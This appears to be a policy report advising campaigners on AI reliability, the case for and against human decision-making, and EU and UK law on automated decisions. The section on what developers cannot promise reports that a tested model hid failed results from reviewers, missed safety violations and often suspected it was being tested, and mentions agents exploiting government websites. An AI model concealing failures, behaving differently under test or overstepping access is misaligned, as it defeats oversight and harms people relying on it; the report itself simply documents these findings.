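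A campaign should be careful with funny examples of AI mistakes. Kelly and colleagues have published about a fifth of their questions, so developers can train models on those and similar ones. A reader who tries a question that AI famously got wrong last year and gets a perfect answer may conclude that the whole campaign is out of date. The general statement that AI can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easy one should stay true for longer than the examples and percentages, though a campaign still has to recheck it.

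### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Some decisions depend on what will happen to a person years later. A social worker, for instance, may have to judge whether a child will be safe at home. This may be hard to predict because the available data is limited, and if so, a more capable AI system won't solve the problem.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. By the child's ninth birthday, researchers had visited the families several times and recorded nearly 13,000 variables. The organisers gave these data on more than 4,000 families to anyone who wanted to compete. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15: the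 child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether a carer had lost a job or entered job training. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The score for each outcome was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

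Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was about 11% smaller than it would have been with no information about the family. A simple model with four variables, most of them facts about the mother when the child was born, did almost as well as the winners.

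The models of 2026 might do somewhat better than the methods available to the teams. But the families that one team found hard to predict were generally hard for the others too, whatever technique they used, which suggests that the data lacked something. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that many life outcomes will remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

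But the limit depends on the outcome and the records. Savcisens and colleagues, in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), trained a model similar to a language model on detailed Danish records of health, work and income. It predicted which people would die within four years better than older methods. A campaign therefore shouldn't say that nobody can predict anything about a person's life. It also shouldn't apply the American result to the fraud score without evidence, because the score estimates whether a claim is false now, which may be easier than predicting a child's grades six years ahead.

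The Challenge did not test caseworkers either, and people who accept its result can still disagree about automated decisions. A supporter could fairly argue that a weak prediction may still beat a human guess, and that a small improvement is worth having when an office allocates help to thousands of families. An opponent could argue that a prediction this weak should never be the reason for taking a child from its parents.

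By contrast, AI has improved very quickly at forecasting world events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the first two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before.

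These results are compatible with those of the Fragile Families Challenge. Someone forecasting a world event can draw on fresh news and the history of similar events, whereas the Challenge teams had a fixed set of survey answers, the last collected six years before the outcome. The Challenge also measured how close predictions came to what happened, while a contest between forecasters measures only who did better. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will tie, though neither can tell you how it will land. A campaign can say that AI now forecasts world events about as well as the best people do, as long as it doesn't imply that the events have become predictable.

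### What developers cannot promise

A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline has failed to do what its user asked. A system can also do something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. This is also a reliability problem, but the public may reasonably expect the developer to rule it out, as they would expect of a company that makes kettles.

At present, developers can't ensure that an AI model consistently acts as they intend. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a briefing on the risks of advanced AI dated 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told the British government that there are "no known methods" for doing so (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these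 techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (reported in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The institute had recently tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that did best on Humanity's First Exam. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when the transcripts included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

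Dhar and Sedoc (2026), writing from outside government, reach a similar view in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They draw on several years of building a system of AI agents to value company shares. They call hard guarantees from the technology itself "practically impossible" and propose rules on how people use it instead. Their main example is an incident in which Anthropic's agents exploited flaws in government websites. Someone could accept their point about guarantees and still prefer a different remedy.

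A campaign should keep this statement about the present separate from the forecast in the same letter. De Zoete and Burnikell also believe that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but describe themselves as "highly uncertain" about it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) uses the forecast to argue for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. A public message that mentions the forecast should include that uncertainty. The lack of a guarantee can be stated without such a caveat, although it doesn't mean that models misbehave most of the time.

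The statement may also need an early review because AI now does part of the work of developing AI. Faisal reports that the letter cites Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Faster research could lead to better safety methods, but also to models for which the existing methods are even less suitable.

### Authority and responsibility

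The authority to make a decision comes from a law or an appointment rather than from a test score. Statements about who holds that authority, and who answers for the decision afterwards, stay true longest. But a legislature can change who decides, and the answer already differs between countries and between kinds of decision. A campaign should have a lawyer check these statements, and check them again whenever the relevant law changes. It should also keep the software's accuracy out of them, because better software could then make them false.

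### Six statements for the public

The statements below are for a general audience in December 2026 and cover both what AI does well and where it fails. Each statement has an expiry date, when somebody should check the evidence again and renew, rewrite or withdraw it. If nobody does, the statement should come off the website until somebody has. The time between checks is shortest where the technology is changing fastest.

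| Statement | Evidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI systems can help prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis; METR's measurement of up to 27 hours, at a 50% success rate | 31 March 2027 |
| AI can solve a hard problem and then get an easy one wrong. Check any date, dose or sum that matters to you. | Kelly and colleagues: 96–98% on a single try, but 86% on average when the best models had to be right consistently | 30 June 2027 |
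| Nobody, human or machine, can say with much confidence from a family's records how a child will be doing at school years later. | The Fragile Families Challenge, with 160 teams, and the later interviews with 40 families | 31 December 2028 |
| AI now forecasts world events about as well as the best human forecasters. Both are sometimes wrong. | The Metaculus comparison for May to August 2026 | 30 April 2027 |
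| The companies that make the most advanced AI cannot guarantee that it will always do what they intend. | The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell; Dhar and Sedoc on guarantees | 31 May 2027 |
| A high test score does not give an AI system the right to decide your benefit claim. The law says who decides. | The benefits law in force where the campaign runs | 31 December 2027, or earlier if the law changes |

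## Reasons for and against keeping a decision in human hands

If a poster tells a benefit claimant that a person must by law decide her claim, she may ask why. People who want to keep decisions in human hands usually give one or more of six reasons. Some depend on how well the software works this year, while others would apply even if it never made a mistake. People who want machines to decide more also have a serious case, because human officials are often inconsistent, biased and slow.

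### Who makes more mistakes

The most familiar argument for human control is that whoever makes fewer harmful mistakes should decide, and that people make fewer than machines do. People do make fewer at some tasks, but not at others. Campaigners who rely on this argument alone will have to support handing a decision to a machine once it makes fewer harmful mistakes than people do.

Bail is the best-known example of a task at which machines may do better than people. An American judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict this. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, but cases are assigned to judges largely by chance, and some judges release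 more people than others. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' cases to estimate what would happen if the strict judges released more people.

In one simulation, following the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both violent and non-violent crime could fall, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

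No court has produced these large gains. They assume that the algorithm's ranking determines who is released, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care about more than the outcome it predicts. The two figures also describe different policies. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk, but someone still has to make the political decision between less crime, fewer people in jail and some of each. The study is therefore good evidence that judges predict badly, but it does little to show who should have the authority to decide.

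*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a randomised trial of about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the hearings, the judge received a recommendation from a scoring formula based on age and criminal record. The judge's decisions matched the formula in 76% of those cases and 70% of the others, but the judge made mistakes just as often with the recommendation as without it. Following the formula automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have committed a crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

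The two studies are compatible, because one simulated a purpose-built algorithm and the other tested a simple formula in practice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, separates three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict better than judges and still change nothing if they ignore it. The review reports mixed results on whether tools predict better than judges and, so far, at most modest effects on real decisions. Most of the tools in use are old statistical formulas. One set of studies measured how often pretrial tools ranked a random defendant who went on to offend or miss court as a higher risk than a random one who didn't. The reported rates were between 64% and 73%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

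Medicine has stronger evidence in favour of AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each set of images. In the other, AI sorted the sets by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

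| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was not clearly worse on that measure, and it did. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

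This is good evidence against insisting that radiologists read the images without AI, because they would miss cancers that they could have found with its help. It doesn't show that AI should read the images alone, since at least one radiologist read every woman's images in both groups. On the four-level scale of human control, the trial compared a person deciding alone with a person deciding with AI help, and the person with AI help did better.

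### Human inconsistency

The case for handing over more decisions doesn't depend on machines being brilliant. In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The two combine as

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

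Suppose four judges give 2, 4, 6 and 8 years for the same offence, and the right sentence is 5. Their average is right, so they have no bias as a group, but their typical error is about 2.2 years. The correct average does not help the defendant who gets 8 years, which is 3 years too many.

According to Mullainathan, an economist who also worked on the bail study, different American judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge is inconsistent from one day to the next. *Noise* covers many other professions, including medicine and insurance. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes a way to detect one troubling form of this problem. If a researcher can predict a judge's decision before the hearing starts, what the person says at the hearing probably makes little difference. The article applies this test to half a million American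 asylum decisions by 441 judges.

Language models appear to sentence more consistently than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges gave the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. But a program that gave every offender ten years would be perfectly consistent and often unjust. The researchers had to measure accuracy against the judges' average sentence, because there is no independent record of the correct sentence for each case. A single model would also repeat any bias in every court that used it, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people who come before that judge.

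In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that machines should not take over decisions just because people decide badly, since judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms handle poorly. Another objection is that people can improve without AI, for example by using a second reader, a checklist or a written guideline to reduce noise.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, uses federal sentencing in the United States as evidence that adding human discretion to a rule can do harm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges, differences between judges rose sharply and almost doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. These changes also suggest that the binding guidelines, which people wrote and the public could read, had reduced some of the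 inconsistency between judges without any machine learning.

### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for keeping public decisions in human hands is that when a decision harms somebody, a person should have to explain it, put it right and, if it was bad enough, lose a job or an election over it. Software can't lose either, so if no person made the decision, nobody will answer for it. Patrick Lin, a philosopher interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), warned that responsibility can become unclear when people have no control, although he did not think that every decision needs human control.

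The psychologist Joshua Greene, in the same article, provides the basis for a good reply. A machine makes a decision only because people have delegated it, so what matters is that they choose deliberately which decisions to delegate. On this view, the head of the benefits office can answer for the fraud score just as a transport minister answers for a bridge whose loads a computer calculated. Huq similarly points out that people choose the training data and the system's goal. They are therefore involved in machine decisions too, but mostly at an earlier point.

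The reply works well for errors that somebody could foresee. The office knows that its setting will flag hundreds of honest claimants, and whoever approved that setting can defend it or resign. The reply works less well when a flexible system does something nobody thought to forbid. Greene himself compares this to telling an employee to solve a problem without adding that he mustn't break the law.

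Accountability justifies requiring a named official who can change or stop the system and who answers for its results, but not a human decision in every case. Requiring a caseworker to sign every file may only shift the blame to someone who had no time to read it.

### Reasons and a hearing

Another argument starts from what the state owes the person affected:

1. A public body that takes something from a person owes her reasons that she can understand and a chance to reply.
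2. Her reply counts only if whoever hears it can change the outcome, even on grounds that nobody foresaw.
3. A machine considers only the facts that its designers chose.
4. A person must therefore hear her.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Huq cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows why such a right appeals to people. When Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance, an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into the result.

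Huq's article is the most thorough attack on this argument. He considers whether accuracy, participation, reason-giving or limits on state power can justify a general right to a human decision, and concludes that none can. He mainly objects that Taylor's story focuses on one mistake, when the important question is how many mistakes the whole system makes. A human reviewer corrects some errors and adds others. In one study he cites, probation officers who overrode a statistical tool made its predictions less accurate overall. Reviewers also can't be sure who is telling the truth, so some undeserving people will win their appeals.

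Huq also doubts that the right people will appeal, because money, education and social class influence who complains. The benefits office's system flags 490 honest claimants a year. If a third of them appeal and the reviewer clears four in five of those, about 131 families get their rent money, but 359 don't, most of them because they never appealed. Retraining the system to flag half as many honest people would spare 245 families, including those who would never have appealed. Huq would spend the money on retraining and regular audits.

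Some of Huq's other objections concern the hearing itself. If a driver was doing 60 where the limit is 50, a hearing has little to consider. Standing before a powerful stranger who may dislike you can be more humiliating than receiving an impersonal result. Courts and officials also make many decisions without giving reasons, and few people object. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. Such a decision would meet standards of accuracy, privacy and equal treatment. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses this idea and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time. In the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, that preference was still growing in 2023.

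Huq's critique is strongest against a right that covers every decision. It is weaker where the law uses an open standard such as "reasonable" or "in the child's interest", because a fact that nobody foresaw can properly change the result. His proposal also helps future claimants more than a current claimant whose rent is already late. An office could improve its system and also hear appeals, although both cost money.

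A fraud score uses a fixed set of entries, but a language model can read a letter about circumstances that nobody expected and can write reasons. The premise that a machine considers only what its designers chose is therefore becoming outdated. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the time from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling. The claimant would receive a full explanation, but if the referee only signed it, it might not describe anyone's actual reasons for refusing her.

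European data protection law already contains a version of the right to a human decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right has achieved none of its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and argues for other ways to protect people's ability to act for themselves. Someone who believes strongly in hearings could accept that conclusion and still ask for a better version of the right.

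### Judgement and understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was disturbed to see people confide in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes the classic argument that people should not let computers judge a person's life, even where a computer could reach the correct answer, because such judgements take an understanding that comes from having lived a human life. He was thinking particularly of the work of judges and psychiatrists.

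The best reply to the objection that machines lack human understanding is to compare results. Nobody examines a judge's inner life before appointing them, and an official with forty files to finish by Friday may not apply much human understanding to any of them. A defendant might well care more about getting the right sentence than about whether it comes from a machine or from someone who has known grief.

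An experiment on judges shows how hard it is to settle with evidence whether a decision should stay with people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent closely, whereas the judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant facts. According to a newspaper column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, this could show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. Anyone who thinks a judge should sometimes feel sympathy will draw the opposite conclusion from someone who thinks a judge never should. In a separate article, *The Role of AI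 in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) favour AI that supports human judges without replacing them.

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision but partly agrees with Weizenbaum. He would not use machines for decisions with ethical elements, because he thought in 2020 that they would not be able to handle these in the foreseeable future. This is a claim about ability, so better models could prove it wrong. Weizenbaum's claim is about what people ought to delegate, so no test result can refute it, but for the same reason it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share his view of judgement.

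### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He doesn't mean that computers seize power. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), puts the argument in three steps:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
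2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse in which software puts each item wherever there is space, so that a book may sit beside a kettle. This saves time and reduces waste, but workers can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that a tax office or a court could end up in the same position after a series of sensible improvements. Citizens would know roughly what the system was for, but he thinks they should also be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, if not every line of code.

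Danaher accepts that good outcomes are part of what makes a decision legitimate, and that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed office would miss. They might also treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, if their designers take care. He therefore argues against simply removing them. But he also doubts the compromise of having people review what the algorithms do. Some systems are too complex to review, and the rest need specialists to review them, so the public would be deferring to experts instead of machines.

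One could object that existing government doesn't meet the requirement in Danaher's first premise either. Most people can't follow a tax code or a criminal trial without a lawyer, and Huq notes that a defendant may find the court as baffling as any algorithm. Danaher answers that people put up with this as a compromise, and that it doesn't justify making matters worse.

The second premise rests partly on trade secrecy, which a law can override, and partly on the difficulty of interpreting models, which research may reduce. But if offices connect many systems that act on each other's output, understanding one model may not help a citizen see why her payment stopped.

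### Many small handovers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) considers the combined effect of many decisions, whereas the arguments so far take one at a time. It argues, roughly, that the economy, the state and other large institutions respond to people's wishes partly because they depend on people's work and participation. Each time an institution replaces some of that participation with AI, it has less reason to respond. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it, but nobody chooses the overall result. Over time, people could lose their influence over the institutions they live under, which the paper argues could be an existential catastrophe. This could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden jump in AI abilities.

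The benefits office could go through a small version of this. AI might first sort the files, then score them, suspend payments, draft the refusals and finally answer the complaints. Each step would shorten the queue, but after ten years the office may employ nobody who has ever decided a claim without the system. A new government that wanted to switch it off would then have no one to do the work.

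*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possibility without measuring how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and a similar scenario, observing that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Governments and voters may react before that happens, or progress may slow. Handing over chores also gives people time and money, which they may use to take more part in public life.

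Even if the argument is right, it gives little reason to reserve any particular decision for people, since having a person decide one more parking fine won't preserve anyone's influence over the state. It better supports policies on the overall shift to AI, such as a public register of what each authority has handed over, or a requirement to keep enough trained staff to take the work back. Huq similarly concludes that scattered individuals who can each demand a human decision are unlikely to check the power of a government or a large company, so he would look for ways to limit the concentration of power directly.

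### Which reasons weaken as AI improves

Campaign messages based on the software's current weaknesses need an expiry date, like the statements about ability in the previous section. The other reasons can go on a poster without one, provided the organiser accepts that some of them are contested values.

| Reason for a human decision | What better AI would do to it |
|---|---|
| Machines make more mistakes | Weaken it, and reverse it for tasks where the machine does better |
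| Someone must answer for the decision | Leave it as it is, because a more accurate system still has no office to lose |
| The person is owed reasons and a hearing | Weaken the claim that machines can't explain or take in new facts, but not the claim to be heard by somebody with authority |
| Judging people takes human understanding | Weaken the claim about ability, but not Weizenbaum's claim about what people ought to delegate |
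| Opaque systems lose legitimacy | Weaken it if systems become easier to follow, strengthen it if they become more complex |
| Small handovers add up | Strengthen it, because a better system makes each handover more attractive |

Better AI also strengthens the case against keeping decisions in human hands. When somebody else's preference for human judgement keeps a machine from finding a patient's cancer, the patient may die of it. The harm from that preference grows as machines improve, and a campaign to reserve decisions for people should be willing to say how large that harm is.

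### Five tests

Before applying any of these reasons to a real decision, an organiser should find out whether the system does at least as well as the people who decide now, on the same task and with the same kind of cases. If it doesn't, there is little to discuss until it improves. If it does, five further questions help to choose a level of human control:

- Stakes: how much can a wrong decision cost the person affected?
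- Reversibility: can somebody undo the decision fully, and soon enough?
- Disagreement over aims: do people agree on what a good decision would achieve?
- Need for a hearing: could something that only the person knows properly change the result?
- Concentration of power: would one system, or whoever controls it, decide for a very large number of people?

The answers don't add up to a score because they point to different remedies. Disagreement over aims, for example, is a reason for an elected body to set the rule, but a machine might still apply it. A strong need for a hearing calls for a person who can overrule the machine's result. Concentration of power may call for independent audits or a second supplier.

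| Test | Parking fine | Cancer screening result | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low | High | Very high |
| Reversibility | A refund is easy | A false alarm usually, a missed cancer often not | Nobody can give the years back |
| Disagreement over aims | Some, mostly about the rule itself | Little, apart from how many false alarms to accept | Deep |
| Need for a hearing | Occasional | Little for reading the images | Strong |
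| Concentration of power | Moderate | High if all clinics use one product | Very high |
| Level of control that fits best | AI decides and a person may step in | A person decides with AI help, for now | A person decides, with AI help at most |

### A parking fine

Suppose a city issues 100,000 parking fines a year from camera images. Having an official check each one for five minutes would take more than 8,300 hours, or about five full-time jobs. If one driver in twenty appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, one employee could hear them all. The city would do better to let the system issue the fines and spend its staff time on drivers who have an explanation, such as that their car broke down or they stopped to help somebody.

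Most of the political disagreement is about where to restrict parking and how high to set the fine. The council should decide both, and it should also monitor how many fines the city issues. As Huq notes in a different context, automation makes a power cheaper to use and may therefore lead a government to use it more. A city that earns money from each fine has an incentive to add cameras.

The case for human review is stronger when a fine grows. If the driver doesn't pay, officials can eventually seize the car they need to get to work. That harm is serious and hard to undo, so a person should examine the case before the seizure, even if the driver never appealed.

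### A cancer screening result

Almost everyone wants breast screening to find cancers early and to avoid frightening healthy women. The remaining question is how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer found, and health authorities can settle that in advance for the whole programme. A woman can't change the reading of her mammogram by arguing, although she should be able to discuss the result with a doctor.

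This makes evidence more decisive here than in the other two cases. The Swedish trial supports having radiologists work with AI, and a clinic that refused to use it would need a good reason. The next step would be a trial in which AI alone cleared the lowest-risk images. If AI missed no more cancers in that group than radiologists do, and radiologists could spend their time on difficult images, most of the arguments for a human reader would no longer be persuasive. Someone would still have to be accountable for the programme, and it would need regular checks, because a flaw in a product used by every clinic could miss the same kind of tumour everywhere.

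A campaign shouldn't list cancer screening as a decision that must always stay with people. It could say that radiologists and AI together currently find more cancers than radiologists alone, and that this division of labour may change.

### A prison sentence

Courts sentence people to prevent new crimes, but also to punish them and to deter others, so sentencing is more than a prediction problem. Citizens disagree about how much each aim should count. Even the predictive part involves a value judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a court should treat a 20% or a 35% chance of reoffending as high risk, and point out that data can't settle this. As with setting the fraud score, either choice harms somebody.

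The defendant may also say something relevant, and the judge who hears it must be able to act on it. A model that set sentences for a whole country would give whoever controlled it enormous power over people's liberty. By all five tests, a person should therefore decide the sentence, even if the software works well.

A model can inform a decision that a person still makes. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* contrasts two tools used to inform parole decisions. One, in Pennsylvania, influenced the parole board's decisions and reduced both violent and non-violent crime. The other, in New York State, was biased and led to low-risk prisoners being wrongly refused parole. A court could also use a model to show a judge how far a proposed sentence departs from those in similar cases. This would address noise directly, though the judge might come to rely on the comparison.

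The strongest objection to leaving sentencing to judges remains that they are inconsistent. A person who cares most about equal treatment could accept all five answers above and still want judges to have less discretion. Binding guidelines would remove some of that discretion. A legislature can debate them, and a defendant's lawyer can read them and argue that they don't fit the case.

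## Decisions the law already reserves for people

Rules in China and in the American state of Wisconsin already leave prison sentences to human judges. Other rules cover loans, medical insurance, therapy and nuclear weapons. Campaign organisers need an accurate list of these rules so that they don't call for rights people already have or tell people to claim rights they don't have.

Many of these rules are weaker than their reputation suggests. Some are statements of intent that no court can enforce, others apply in only one American state, and the EU postponed several of its own in 2026.

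### Article 22 and automated decisions

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An online shop's choice of which shoes to advertise would not normally have a significant enough effect.

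The article describes a right, but the court treats it as a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if the person never objects. An organisation may let software decide only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a national or EU law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. On the scale of human control, these exceptions therefore allow AI to decide only if a person can step in.

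The preamble names monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. A benefits office could therefore lawfully use software to suspend a claim, if its country has such a law and the law contains the safeguards. An organiser should look up that law before telling claimants that a person must decide.

The GDPR doesn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token involvement isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. If a caseworker examines the file properly, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if a fraud score influenced her decision.

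### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender had refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

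That argument would have left her with nobody to ask, because the agency claimed not to decide anything and the lender, which did decide, generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

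The judgment didn't ban credit scores. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) explains that the German court still had to examine whether German law provides a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency creates one. The judgment also didn't set a percentage for "strongly", so a lender that overrules one low score in five can't be sure whether it meets that test.

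The same reasoning might help a benefit claimant. If the benefits office buys its fraud scores from a supplier and suspends nearly every claim that the scores flag, she could argue that the score is the decision, even though a caseworker suspends the claim. Courts don't have to accept this argument, because the judgment is about credit agencies, but its broad reading of "decision" supports her.

In February 2025 the same court considered trade secrets again, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer must receive an explanation they can understand of how the company used their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer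 may see.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword it, in a package separate from its amendments to the AI Act. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, opposes the proposal as a move away from a general ban towards easier automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states then agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Article 22 applies in its old form until Parliament and the member states agree on a text, so a leaflet that quotes it needs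 an early expiry date.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed this part. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four articles, which took effect in February 2026. A British organisation may now let software take most significant decisions without relying on a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's health or religion.

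The act treats a decision as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the practical scope of the rule could change without a new act.

In both systems, people who complain can usually get their case reviewed. The systems differ most in how they treat people who don't complain. In the EU, an organisation breaks the law if it automates a serious decision without one of the three exceptions, even if nobody objects. In Britain, the same decision is usually lawful, and protection depends on people using their safeguards. Supporters of the change can fairly point to quicker and cheaper decisions, most of which nobody wants to dispute. But if Huq is right that money and education influence who complains, the people with the most to lose may benefit least from those safeguards. A British campaign therefore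 has a stronger reason than an EU one to explain how to ask for a review.

### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows the current list of banned practices. In simplified form, the act bans AI that:

- manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
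- scores people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- builds facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
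- uses biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifies people live in public places for the police, outside a few listed purposes;
- generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The new bans on intimate images and abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A provider breaks them by selling a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. A person or firm using the system breaks them only by generating such material on purpose. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Formal enforcement of the older bans began on 2 August 2026,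 according to the law firm Reed Smith.

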